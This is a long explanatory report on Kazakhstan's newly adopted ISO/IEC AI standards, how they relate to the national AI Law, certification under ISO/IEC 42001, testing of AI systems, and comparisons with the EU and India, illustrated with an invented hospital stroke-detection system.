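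| Use high-quality, representative data (10) | ISO/IEC 24668 | Partly; it covers the organisation's processes |
| Keep documentation (15) | ISO/IEC 5339 and 23894 | Partly; the AI ministry decides what the file must contain |
| Tell users about the system's characteristics and limitations (7) | ISO/IEC 5339 | Partly; providers are asked to consider limitations |
| Explain results that affect a user's rights (16) | None | No method for producing an explanation |
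| Support users and show them the user agreement (15) | None | |
| Label synthetic content visibly and in machine-readable form (21) | None | The AI ministry sets the procedure for machine-readable forms |
| Avoid the banned functions (17) | None | A risk assessment may reveal one |

The risk management requirements match closely enough that one process could serve both purposes. The owner would need to add the law's yearly deadline and a check for banned functions. The hospital's register would need little change, but it should also record foreseeable misuse, such as running the stroke system on routine scans.

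Reliability is the most serious gap, because neither the law nor the standards set a minimum accuracy. Deputy AI minister Dmitry Mun told the Senate that the government had built more than ten AI assistants with various state bodies and that 80 to 85% of their answers were accurate. Developers then train such systems further, to 90–95% or 99%. To improve the assistant on public services, 150 employees of service centres wrote questions and answers. A wrong answer about a public service usually means a wasted trip, so 85% may be tolerable at first, but it would not be for a system that looks for strokes.

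### Does compliance protect a company?

Neither the AI Law nor the standardisation law gives a company any benefit for following an AI standard. Even if a hospital has complete ISO/IEC 23894 documentation, the AI ministry could still find its measures inadequate under Article 18.

The file might help in court. The AI Law refers claims for damage to the Civil Code, under which someone who caused harm can generally escape liability by proving they were not at fault. A hospital that can produce its tests, its instructions to doctors and its yearly reviews has better evidence that it was careful than one that kept no records. However, the Code also imposes liability without fault for especially dangerous activities, where such evidence would help much less. Whether a court would treat the use of any AI system as an especially dangerous activity is an open question.

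Records can also count against the hospital. Its register would show that the board knew about missed strokes, accepted a remaining risk score of 10 and went ahead. The decision may have been sensible, but a patient's lawyer would cite the register.

Insurers may eventually care more about the standards than the state does. The lower house had allowed only voluntary insurance against damage from AI, but the Senate also allowed compulsory insurance where other laws provide for it. An insurer could then refuse to cover owners who don't manage risks according to a recognised standard.

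### Two ministries

The trade ministry approves the standards, and the AI ministry regulates AI. President Tokayev created the AI ministry by decree on 18 September 2025, according to Unicase. The seven standards were announced about a month later, so much of the work on them was presumably under way before the ministry existed.

This division may help explain why the AI Law and the standards don't refer to each other. The trade ministry's Committee can approve a standard and decide how other bodies may cite standards in legal acts. But the AI ministry writes the rules under the AI Law, including the list of required documentation, so it is better placed to require that a standard be followed. Unicase describes the AI ministry as working with the Ministry of Science and Higher Education on "research and standards", and doesn't mention the trade ministry there.

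National Information Technologies JSC helped to draft the standards and operates the National AI Platform, on which state bodies develop and test AI products. It could apply the standards there without waiting for either ministry to make them compulsory.

Under the standardisation law, whoever developed a national standard is responsible for explaining it. The trade ministry hasn't said who developed which standard, so a company that finds a passage unclear can't tell from the announcement whom to ask.

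### Medicine and banking

Medicine may be the first field to get binding rules for AI. A healthcare bill that passed its first reading on 25 November 2026 would set safety requirements for medical AI and leave doctors responsible for diagnoses and treatment. It needs two more readings, and the lawmaker Arman Dzhansengirov expects parliament to finish work on it by the end of the year. The Times of Central Asia's report on the bill does not name any standard.

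The Ministry of Healthcare had already drafted rules in May. AI systems would have to pass clinical tests of their diagnostic accuracy, and the ministry would enter approved ones in a register and monitor their safety in use. First Vice Minister Timur Sultangaziyev told parliament that applications would have to succeed in pilot projects before wider use. The lawmaker Asylkhan Kozhakhmetov wanted the basic principles in the legislation itself, which would make them harder for the ministry to change.

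These rules would go well beyond the AI Law, which lets developers stay off the trusted list. They would also need details that the general AI standards lack, such as how many scans a test must include and from which patients. More specialised standards would help more, such as ISO 14971 on risk management for medical devices and IEC 62304 on medical software, though neither sets a pass mark for a stroke detector.

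The bill's provisions on medical images may need a compulsory standard even more. Kazakh hospitals use different information systems, and the bill would allow them to store X-rays and CT scans in a single system, so that specialists in Astana and Almaty could review scans from district hospitals. A voluntary standard would be a poor fit, because a shared archive works only if every hospital supplies images in a compatible format.

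Madina Abylkasymova, who chairs Kazakhstan's financial regulator, said in 2025 that it would not introduce "artificial constraints" until uniform global standards for AI exist. Until then, the existing rules on cybersecurity, data and risk apply to decisions by people and algorithms alike. About 75% of the country's banks already use AI and 88% plan to use more of it, according to National Bank figures in The Times of Central Asia.

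If she meant technical standards, several were already available, and her government was adopting some of them. She more likely meant international agreement on how to supervise banks that use AI, which no ISO/IEC text provides. Waiting for that agreement has a drawback, because some market participants privately fear blind spots as the models grow more complex.

### The European Union and India

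Unlike Kazakhstan, the European Union has tied its AI standards to its AI law. Article 40 of the AI Act (2024) gives companies that follow a harmonised standard a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume a high-risk system built to the standard meets the requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard for particular requirements of the Act. Once the Commission accepts the finished text, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption applies from then on. A company may choose another method, but it must then show that the method is good enough.

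Adopting an ISO/IEC text is not enough to create this presumption. Europe has adopted ISO/IEC 23894, yet following it doesn't count as proof of compliance with the AI Act. This is partly because ISO/IEC 23894 deals with risks to an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A hospital could manage its own risks well by insuring itself against lawsuits, yet do little to protect its patients. For the same reason, a Kazakh exporter shouldn't expect an ST RK ISO/IEC designation to satisfy European authorities.

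The European standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. No draft reached public enquiry until October 2025, when prEN 18286 on quality management did. CEN and CENELEC then shortened their procedures, hoping to have the main texts ready by the end of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, partly because companies had no standards to work with. Under the proposal, the duties would apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and by August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. At the end of 2025 the Official Journal still listed no harmonised standard for the AI Act. When a law is linked to standards, delays in writing them can hold up the law.

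India is closer to Kazakhstan in its use of standards. It adopted ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 5339 unchanged, and its national standards are voluntary unless the government issues a quality control order. Many goods, including toys, are covered by such orders, but there is no known order for the AI standards. India also has no general AI statute, and the guidelines its government published in November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures. An Indian hospital and a Kazakh one can therefore read the same guidance on AI applications, and neither has to follow it. But the law requires the Kazakh hospital to manage the risks of its stroke system, which gives it a practical reason to consult a standard on how to do so.

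## Can a company be certified, or an AI system tested?

A Kazakh company can already get its AI management certified, though probably not against any of the seven national standards. The certificate would be based on ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for AI management, and would most likely come from a foreign certification body. Official testing of AI systems is further off because the state centre meant to do it has no known operator or opening date.

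### Which standards can an auditor use?

On certification, the ministry's text on gov.kz uses "could" where Kazinform's version uses "will". The more cautious wording is justified, although a translator may have introduced the difference, since both versions come from the ministry.

ISO/IEC 5339 and ISO/IEC 23894 are guidance, so they contain almost nothing an auditor could certify against. ISO/IEC 22989 is a glossary and sets no rules of conduct to check. ISO/IEC 24668, on big data, comes closest to supporting certification because an assessor can use it to rate an organisation's processes, but it sets no pass mark.

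It is unclear whether Kazakhstan has adopted ISO/IEC 42001. No standard designated ST RK ISO/IEC 42001 has been found, and it is unlikely to be one of the two unidentified texts. According to The Caspian Post, Yessenbekova didn't mention management systems when she listed the subjects, and a ministry that wanted to promote certification had good reason to name the standard that allows it. Adoption would also require a translation, since ISO (2023) offers no Russian version.

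Companies can be certified to an international standard before Kazakhstan adopts it. The Export Credit Agency of Kazakhstan holds certificates for its anti-bribery system under both the international ISO 37001:2016 and the national ST RK ISO 37001-2017. The certification body CERT International issued both. The national certificate may help in a Kazakh tender that cites the ST RK number, but a foreign partner would look at the international one.

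### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

A management system here means the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run some part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, describes the standard as suitable for organisations of any size that develop, deploy or rely heavily on AI.

To get a certificate, the invented hospital would have to adopt an AI policy, name the people responsible, and assess and treat its risks. The risk register, which was optional under ISO/IEC 23894, would become evidence for the auditor. The hospital would also have to assess how its systems could affect individuals and society, separately from assessing risks to its own objectives.

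An annex lists 38 controls, including records of where data came from, event logs, a way for staff to report concerns, and information for users. The hospital may leave out a control, but it has to explain why in a document called a statement of applicability.

The hospital still sets its own risk limit, as it would under ISO/IEC 23894. The auditor checks that the hospital applied the limit consistently and referred scores above it to the board.

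### How certification works

ISO writes the standards but doesn't certify anyone. Independent certification bodies do that for a fee, following much the same procedure for AI as for quality or information security.

1. Scope. The hospital decides which departments and AI systems the certificate will cover. It could include the stroke system and leave out the chatbot, so a reader of the certificate should always check the scope.
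2. Preparation. The hospital introduces the policies and routines and runs them long enough to produce records.
3. Internal audit. Staff who don't audit their own work, or hired outsiders, look for gaps. Senior managers then review the results.
4. Stage 1 of the external audit. The certification body reads the documents and judges whether the hospital is ready.
5. Stage 2. The auditors interview staff and examine samples of records. If the register says that staff test the stroke system before using a new scanner, an auditor can ask for the results from the last scanner. A serious failure blocks the certificate until the hospital corrects it, while a plan for correction is usually enough for a minor one.
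6. Decision. Someone at the certification body who didn't take part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate, which normally lasts three years.
7. Surveillance. Auditors return at least once a year to check part of the system. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the hospital lets its routines lapse.
8. Recertification. A fuller audit before the three years are up starts the next cycle.

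Kazakh organisations already go through this cycle for other standards. A 2024 anti-bribery audit report from the Republican TV and Radio Corporation "Kazakhstan" has boxes for stage 1, stage 2, surveillance and recertification, and records a two-day visit by two auditors. With so little time, auditors have to rely on samples. Kazakhstan Housing Company passed its first surveillance audit under the same standard after its senior managers took a course in August 2025.

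ISO sells the text of ISO/IEC 42001 for 225 Swiss francs, a small part of the cost of certification. Most of the cost is auditors' fees and staff time, and there are no sound figures for either in Kazakhstan. The software company Intetics reported in a press release on California Newswire that the process took four months. A hospital that has never had a management system would probably need longer.

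### Who checks the certification bodies?

Organisations pay the certification bodies that audit them, which gives those bodies a reason to be quick and lenient. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is meant to limit this. It adds AI-specific rules to the general standard for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 17021-1.

According to the standards seller iTeh, ISO/IEC 42006 covers the choice of the audit team, remote audits, surveillance, and the suspension and withdrawal of certificates. Its annexes cover audit time, with worked examples, and include a certificate template. The rules on time are probably the most important in practice, because without them a certification body could win customers by offering a one-day audit of a company with fifty AI systems.

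Accreditation bodies use ISO/IEC 42006 to decide whether a certification body is competent. They also need some preparation. Britain's accreditation body, for example, ran a pilot for ISO/IEC 42001 with a few certification bodies. In many countries a firm without accreditation may still sell certificates, so a buyer should check who accredited the issuer and for which standard.

Mutual recognition makes a certificate useful abroad. Accreditation bodies from different countries examine each other's work and, if satisfied, sign an arrangement to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. A company in Germany can then accept a certificate from an accredited body in Almaty without investigating that body itself. The arrangement doesn't oblige the company to accept the certificate, and regulators have to accept it only if their own rules require them to.

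Kazakhstan's accreditation body is the National Center of Accreditation. According to the U.S. Commerce Department's guide for exporters, Kazakhstan joined the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation in 2010 and the International Accreditation Forum, which dealt with certification bodies, in 2013. Members are recognized only for particular kinds of certificate, and it is unclear whether Kazakhstan's recognition covers certificates for AI management systems. The guide also warns that "legal and technical inconsistencies" keep Kazakhstan from fully applying international standards when it assesses conformity.

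A Kazakh company can avoid this uncertainty by hiring a certification body accredited abroad for ISO/IEC 42001. The company would then depend on the standing of the foreign accreditation body instead of Kazakhstan's.

### Who holds a certificate?

No Kazakh organisation is publicly known to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but certificates are no longer rare elsewhere. Yandex became the first Russian holder in July 2025 after an audit by TÜV AUSTRIA, according to www1.ru's *Russian Artificial Intelligence Meets Global Safety and Ethics Standards* (2025). KPMG (2025) announced a certificate for its international entity, in addition to those held by its member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the USA. Each certificate covers only the organisation within its scope, so a KPMG client in Kazakhstan can't rely on the Spanish firm's certificate.

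Saudi Arabia's standards body obtained a certificate for itself in March 2026 (BSI, *SASO is first organization in Saudi Arabia to achieve AIMS certification*, 2026). KazStandard could do the same to learn what an audit involves before recommending one to companies.

Some Kazakh companies already have much of what they would need for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE, 2025) announced that it and its clearing centre had passed audits under ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. Orda.kz's *Kcell Receives Certification for Information Security* reports that the telecommunications operator Kcell also holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same chapter structure as these standards, so the companies could extend their existing internal audits and management reviews to AI. ISO sells ISO/IEC 42001 and 27001 together at a 10%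 discount.

### Testing a system

A certified hospital can still have a poor stroke detector, because the auditor checks whether the hospital tests the detector, keeps the results and acts on them, but doesn't run the detector on new scans. Even www1.ru's favourable report on Yandex says that the certificate covers the management system, not the technologies.

| Check | What the examiner looks at | What remains unknown about the stroke system |
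|---|---|---|
| Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 | The hospital's policies, routines and records | How many strokes it misses |
| Accuracy test | Its answers on scans with confirmed diagnoses | How it performs on other scanners and patients |
| Robustness test | Whether small changes to a scan alter the answer | Whether the answer was right in the first place |
| Security evaluation under ISO/IEC 15408 | Protection against specified attacks | Errors that occur without an attacker |

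An audit under the AI Law, which Khamidullina describes as mandatory for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, is separate from all four.

International standards for testing do exist. KazStandard's online shop sells both parts of ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, although a text sold there isn't necessarily a national standard. The second part, which costs 142,473 tenge (about $310), covers formal methods, meaning mathematical proof. For a given scan, the tester tries to prove that the system's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount, ε. The tester can't try every variant of the scan, because a 512 × 512 image would have 3^262,144 of them even if each pixel could only stay the same or become one step lighter or darker.

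Such a proof would assure a hospital that slight noise from a scanner can't change the system's reading from a stroke to a healthy brain. It would not show that the system is accurate, because a system that never reported a stroke would also be perfectly robust.

Accuracy tests are simpler in principle, but the details matter a great deal. Kazakhstan's government assistant, eGov GPT, is an example. It launched in spring 2026 and offers about 50 public services, and the government wants it to offer 150 by the end of the year. *Kazakhstan Should Test eGov GPT in Kazakh and Russian Before Taking It Abroad* (Elliott Ahn, 2026) cites staff tests of an earlier assistant, eGov AI, which scored 84% on 2,475 questions in Kazakh, while a "general version" scored 86%.

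If the Kazakh questions were a fair sample, chance could shift the first score by about one and a half percentage points either way. The second score is harder to interpret because the published figures don't include the number of questions or their language, so they don't show whether the assistant serves Kazakh speakers worse than Russian speakers. The tests checked only answers, but eGov GPT also prepares applications, so a citizen could get a correct explanation and still end up with the wrong form.

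Ahn proposes a better test. Native speakers would write the same realistic scenarios in Kazakh and Russian for every service, and several testers would try each one, typed and spoken. Requests that mix the two languages would form a separate group. Using official procedures as the answer key, the testers would record whether the assistant guided the visitor to the right service and whether it called a consultant when it should have. Ahn also wants the results published.

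The test would need repeating whenever the system changed substantially. eGov GPT can call on several language models, including the national model AlemLLM, and replacing one of them could suddenly change the system's accuracy. A management certificate could remain valid through such a change if the operator followed its own procedure for changes.

### The planned testing centre

In its October 2025 announcement, the ministry described a "testing and reference center" for AI, then in preparation. The center would include an AI Standards Hub with a laboratory and facilities for certification and testing. It would also be a platform for work with ISO, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies) and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that has published widely used AI principles.

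The ministry named no operator, budget or opening date for the centre, and no later news of it has appeared, so as far as the public record shows, it was still a plan in December 2026. Some of the international cooperation has gone ahead without it. A Kazakh representative became ISO's regional manager for Russian-speaking countries in 2025, and in September 2026 the ITU added specifications based on a Kazakh government analytics system to its global repository.

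An article in KazStandard's technical journal reports that Kazakh laboratories lack modern equipment and test methods, which makes some products difficult or even impossible to certify. As an AI laboratory, the centre would need computers more than measuring instruments, and computers are fairly easy to buy. Test data would be harder to get. To examine Cerebra properly, the centre would need scans that the developer had never seen, taken on old and new scanners and with confirmed diagnoses, and a lawful basis for using the patients' data.

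Even a well-equipped laboratory would have little to certify systems against until the government sets the minimum product requirements it promised in the Concept.

The U.S. Commerce Department lists both KazStandard and the National Center of Accreditation as subordinate to the Committee. If the Committee also ran the new centre, one state body would approve the standards, certify companies and oversee the organisation that accredits certifiers. Foreign partners would reasonably ask whether the centre could lose its accreditation for poor work.

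### Would a certificate help exporters?

The ministry argues that certification would let Kazakh companies show they meet international requirements and gain the trust of partners at home and abroad. This is plausible for a company that sells software to large foreign businesses. A bank in Dubai that knows little about Kazakh developers could accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence of orderly management, and might send a shorter questionnaire. But the benefit would come from the international standard and an accredited auditor, and the seven national standards would help mainly as preparation.

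A certificate matters less in markets where a regulator decides who may sell. Europe has adopted the standard as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, but the catalogue page for the Estonian edition (EVS, 2026) lists no linked EU directive or regulation. A certificate therefore doesn't appear to give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

Cerebra's experience supports this more sceptical view. Temirlan Ziyatov, chair of the Kazakh AI association Qaz.AI, recalls in The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Seeks Balance Between AI Innovation and Regulation* that the company entered the American market and prepared its product for certification by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. He doesn't say that the FDA approved it. The FDA examines a device for a particular medical use, so Cerebra would need evidence of how well its product performs on scans. The management standard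 that matters most to the FDA is ISO 13485, which covers quality in medical device companies and became part of the agency's rules in February 2026.

Ziyatov says foreign investors asked why Kazakhstan wasn't using the system and why its health ministry wasn't buying it. His colleagues looked into this and found that start-ups had trouble registering software as a medical device and faced outdated rules that didn't account for AI. Ziyatov speaks for an association that represents companies, so he has an interest in stressing the obstacles. He also criticizes founders, saying that many believe a strong product is enough and overlook the rules.

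The investors' question suggests that a record of use at home can matter as much to an exporter as a certificate, and Cerebra now has such a record. The health ministry's planned clinical tests and register of approved AI systems would probably help the next medical start-up more than ISO/IEC 42001 certification, because foreign investors could see that a regulator had examined the product itself.

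## Do standards like these change how AI is built and used?

Standards like these probably change how some organisations manage AI, but there is no good evidence yet that they make the systems themselves safer or more accurate. ISO/IEC 42001, the requirements standard, was published only in December 2023. Most of the evidence on it comes from lists of certificate holders, a survey by a company that sells certification, and firms' accounts of their own work. The record of older standards on quality and the environment is moderately encouraging.

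### The case for the standards

Small organisations may have the most to gain from a ready-made procedure. A five-person start-up in Almaty has no risk department, and without a text like ISO/IEC 23894 it would have to draw up its own list of AI risks. Some larger companies report a similar benefit. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London AI video company valued at $4 billion, told CEPA (the Center for European Policy Analysis) that standards gave the company a structure for managing AI risks, data security and privacy. He also considers laws like the EU's AI Act too rigid to keep pace with the technology, though his company has an interest in this view because it would have to obey them.

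Standards can also help buyers. Developers know how they trained a model and what limitations they found, while a state body that buys it usually doesn't. Aidar Kurmashev, who heads Asian studies at KISI, Kazakhstan's presidential institute for strategic studies, made this point in the Atyrau weekly Ак Жайык on 2 October 2026. He said a buyer should know what tests a product has passed, the limits of its reliability and who must respond if it fails. Common international requirements would make suppliers easier to compare and give Kazakh developers something to aim for in foreign markets.

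Companies that follow a voluntary standard may be better prepared for later laws. Some of the European standards being written for the AI Act adapt ISO/IEC texts. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system will therefore have done much of the preparation for the Act, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), though its certificate creates no legal presumption that it complies. A Kazakh company that already follows ISO/IEC 23894 has similarly begun preparing for the yearly risk review in the AI Law.

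### Who uses the AI standards?

CEPA reports that AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, although the largest companies' certificates cover only parts of their AI operations. The list shows that corporate customers want a certificate, but not that the standard changed how these companies work. Anthropic, for example, published its own policy on dangerous AI capabilities in September 2023, about three months before ISO/IEC 42001 appeared.

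Figures for ordinary companies are less reliable. BSI reports that 26% of organisations are taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. That seems high, because only 20% of enterprises in the European Union used AI in 2025, according to EVS. BSI probably surveyed larger or more AI-minded companies, and "taking steps" could mean little more than buying a copy of the standard. BSI also sells certification, so it benefits if companies believe their competitors are already aligning.

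ISO's yearly survey has firmer numbers for older standards. Global STD's *Infografia ISO Survey 2024 EN* (2025) lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 on quality, 676,232 for ISO 14001 on the environment and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. It gives no figure for ISO/IEC 42001. The most similar standard is ISO/IEC 27001, which after almost twenty years had about one certificate for every fifteen under ISO 9001. AI certificates could likewise remain concentrated among technology companies and their suppliers.

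*TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a supply-chain company, introduced an AI management system alongside Sidekick, an assistant that runs on large language models. The company first compared the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 with its existing management systems, and reused much of its information security work. It also set up metrics to monitor the assistant and planned regular interviews with the groups of employees whose use of AI could benefit the company most.

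These are sensible changes, and the interviews could reveal problems that an automatic metric would miss. But this is one company's account of itself, with no similar company for comparison. TVS SCS UK might have interviewed its employees anyway.

*CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way of scoring AI risks, cites several studies that associate ISO/IEC 42001 with better organisational practice. Better practice is easier to achieve than better results, because a company can improve its ethics policy without changing any of its chatbot's answers.

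### What happened with older standards?

Companies choose whether to certify, and well-run ones may find it easier, so certified companies may perform better even if the standard has no effect. Suppose certified hospitals miss 5% of strokes and other hospitals miss 8%. If the certified hospitals already missed 5% before certification, the standard did not lower their rate. A good study therefore compares similar organisations before and after some of them adopt the standard.

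In 2010, David Levine and Michael Toffel compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that didn't, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales and employment grew by roughly a tenth more. Adopters also became somewhat more likely to report no injuries at work, but the study found no clear change in the cost of injuries. Matching can account for a company's size and industry, but hardly for its managers' ambition, so better management may still explain part of the difference.

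The environmental evidence is more relevant to AI, because ISO 14001 sets no limit on pollution, just as ISO/IEC 42001 sets none on errors. A 2005 study by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash covered more than 3,000 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers accounted for past emissions, past compliance and the fact that facilities chose whether to certify.

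A standard without numerical limits can therefore improve results under some conditions. The American facilities had to report their toxic emissions, and regulators could penalise them for breaking separate legal limits. Kazakh hospitals have no comparable duty to publish how many strokes their AI systems miss. Without that duty, hospital managers have less reason to make sure a good procedure reduces errors, and researchers have less data to check whether it does.

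Studies of ISO/IEC 27001 disagree about its commercial value. A 2016 study by Hsu, Wang and Lu found no significant effect on companies' financial performance, while a 2022 study by Podrecca and colleagues found higher profitability and labour productivity among 143 certified companies listed in the United States. Neither result shows whether certified companies lose less data, which is what matters most to customers.

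### Do good procedures lead to good systems?

The most common objection to these standards is that they govern an organisation's procedures, not the results of its AI. Recent work largely agrees that this is how they work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that a certificate does not show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, and notes that the standard for certification bodies also states this. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), ISO/IEC 42001 does not define which risks are high or unacceptable, but leaves that to context, contracts or the law.

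It also has no technical classification of the ways AI can fail, according to *CORTEX*. An organisation may therefore follow the whole procedure and still overlook a kind of failure it has never heard of. The list of risk sources in ISO/IEC 23894 fills only part of this gap.

The gap is clearest in physical machines. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. A company could have a risk policy, trained staff and complete records and still operate a car that does this. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) applies its method to this case retrospectively. The method keeps the ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 audit finding unchanged and adds a separate judgement about the security of the system itself, so a reader can see that an organisation passed the audit even though its system has a weakness.

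Supporters can reply that nobody proposed a management standard as a replacement for testing. Management procedures determine whether anyone runs the tests, keeps the results and has the authority to stop the system. Other tools can then examine the system in detail. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), for example, uses a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that takes assessors through a system's technical properties step by step.

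SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee for AI, is also working on a series of standards for testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. This reply is fair as long as buyers know that certification doesn't mean the product was tested. A hospital manager who sees "ISO certified" in a brochure may well assume that it was.

### Who decides what is fair?

Technical committees can end up making moral and political choices. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this objection in 2021 to the EU's draft AI Act, under which standards bodies would in effect decide what many of the requirements meant.

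ISO/IEC TS 12791, for example, describes techniques for treating "unwanted bias" in machine learning, but someone has to decide which bias is unwanted. Suppose our invented hospital's stroke system misses 4% of strokes in men and 8% in women. The hospital could make it more sensitive for women until the two rates are equal, but healthy women would then receive more false alarms than healthy men. A committee of engineers has no special authority to decide which difference is fairer.

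This objection is weaker in Kazakhstan than in Europe, because the AI Law doesn't rely on the standards. The general texts also weaken it by leaving such choices to each organisation, although this doesn't make the choices more democratic.

ISO lists Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law among SC 42's liaison organisations, which can comment on drafts but can't vote on them. Most of the other liaisons represent industries, professions or international institutions.

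### Does Kazakhstan have a say?

An older list shows Kazakhstan as one of SC 42's 39 participating members. It probably still is one, which would give it a vote on drafts. Individual countries' votes are not normally public, so it is unclear whether Kazakhstan supported the texts it later adopted.

Kazakhstan's single vote has little weight in the subcommittee, which had 49 participating and 26 observing members by September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). A draft at the enquiry stage fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Even if only the 49 participating members voted and none abstained, Kazakhstan would need at least twelve other members to vote with it to block a draft.

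*Overview of LITD 30*, from India's standards bureau (BIS), explains that countries have more influence earlier, when experts registered in a working group help write the draft. By the time national bodies comment, the structure is usually settled, and a comment is more likely to change a sentence than the document's purpose.

The leadership posts show who does most of this work. The business plan lists 19 in SC 42 and its working groups. The United States and Ireland hold four each, Japan three, Britain two, and China, Italy, France, South Africa, Switzerland and Australia one each. Kazakhstan holds none. About a third of SC 42's member countries are developing nations, but they hold only two of the 19 posts if China is counted as a developing nation.

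Large companies also have an advantage, because they can pay employees to spend years on a draft. Online participation reduces the cost, and about half of the roughly 250 people at a typical plenary meeting attend remotely, but a start-up would still have to give up an engineer's time.

Rich countries and big companies have the advantage, but others can take part in writing standards, as India did with ISO/IEC 5339. Ireland has about a quarter of Kazakhstan's population but holds as many of the leading posts as the United States. Its large technology sector helps, as does its focus on a few subjects.

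Kazakhstan has spread its efforts more widely, participating in 123 ISO technical committees and observing 27 others, according to ISO. KazStandard lists the Kazakh organisation behind each of the country's four IEC committee memberships. A national committee on information technology, TC 34, based at the national infocommunications holding Zerde, represents Kazakhstan in the ISO/IEC subcommittee on connecting IT equipment. TC 34 would be a natural place for AI experts too.

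KazStandard also wants a larger role at ISO, its deputy director general, Zhazira Shuykebayeva, said at a meeting with ISO's head of technical programmes, Sally Swingewood, according to *Kazakhstan Enters the International ISO Arena* (2025). Kazakhstan has since put forward candidates for ISO's central boards. A seat on one would bring prestige and some influence over procedure, but two or three experts who regularly attend SC 42's working groups would probably do more for the content of the AI standards.

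### Price and age

ISO sells most of its standards, and the Kazakh editions probably aren't free either. KazStandard's shop charges 142,473 tenge for one part of the standard on neural networks. At that rate, a set of seven texts would cost about a million tenge ($2,200), which a large bank would hardly notice but a start-up might. The Kazakh editions may well be cheaper.

The price also makes the standards harder to criticise. A patient or journalist who wants to know what a hospital means by "we follow the AI standard" has to buy it. ISO and national bodies fund their work partly through sales, so making everything free would require other funding. They can make exceptions for texts that everyone needs. ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports that in 2023 SC 42 backed a request to make its vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, free. Kazakhstan could make its official translation free if its agreement with ISO and IEC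 permits it.

Outdated standards are a harder problem to fix. SC 42 had published 40 documents by September 2025 and was working on 61 more, but its plans extend over years in which AI companies will replace their models several times. The group on testing expects to deal within about three years with machine-learning systems that don't keep learning while in use, and in five years or more with those that do. The group on computational methods also puts possible work on AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, at five years or more, which already looks late.

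Standards that describe procedures go out of date more slowly than standards that describe technology. Asking who can stop the system is as useful for an AI agent in 2026 as it was for a simple classifier in 2018. The examples and lists of risks go out of date sooner, and readers use them to work out how the general advice applies to them. A hospital could update its own list every few months without waiting for ISO to revise the standard.

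More specialised documents may eventually help. SC 42's joint group on health is planning a framework for managing the risks of healthcare AI that isn't a medical device, and criteria for deciding when a clinic is ready to adopt AI. The criteria would suit many Kazakh hospitals better than anything in the likely set of seven standards.

### The debate in Kazakhstan

Kurmashev thinks international requirements are useful but insufficient. He was commenting on President Tokayev's proposal to study an American agreement on superintelligence as a possible international model, not on the seven standards. The agreement provides for internal monitoring, a separate internal check on that monitoring, an independent external audit, and oversight by a committee of the company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal penalties.

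Kurmashev argues that even a system that has passed an international audit needs a further assessment for use in Kazakhstan. He says this assessment should consider the language, the data, the field of use and the consequences of a mistake. He thinks it matters most where AI helps make decisions about people's rights.

He is right, as the two government assistants show. An auditor abroad could confirm that a developer tests its chatbot carefully without learning how the chatbot handles a question that mixes Kazakh and Russian. The ISO/IEC texts are consistent with this argument, because they define validation in terms of a specific intended use. But they can't provide the Kazakh questions and local scans needed for testing, or the people to check the answers.

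Kazakh legal scholars also worry about copying foreign rules. *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, which treats national AI standards as still to be written, compares direct adoption of international norms, a mixture of international and local rules, and minimal regulation, and favors the mixture. Direct adoption would make Kazakh rules predictable and compatible with foreign ones, but they might fit local conditions poorly. If the seven standards are unchanged translations, as seems likely, the trade ministry has so far chosen direct adoption.

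The article also argues that voluntary ethical rules are unlikely to have much effect, since developers will often put income first, yet it criticizes the AI Law for overregulation. These positions are compatible, but they leave little room between rules that companies ignore and rules that stop them from building anything. The article suggests national standards that vary with risk, from voluntary codes for video games and spam filters to strict limits in medicine.

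The mixed approach needs capable institutions, but the available figures on them are old. The article repeats 2023 scores from the Concept, in which Kazakhstan scored 45.78 overall, 74.11 for data availability, 38.55 for human capital and 30.80 for infrastructure. It scored zero for vision because it had no AI strategy at the time. It has since gained a strategy, an AI ministry and a supercomputer, so at least the vision and infrastructure scores are out of date. The scores also cover the country as a whole, so they don't show how many companies could carry out a risk assessment.

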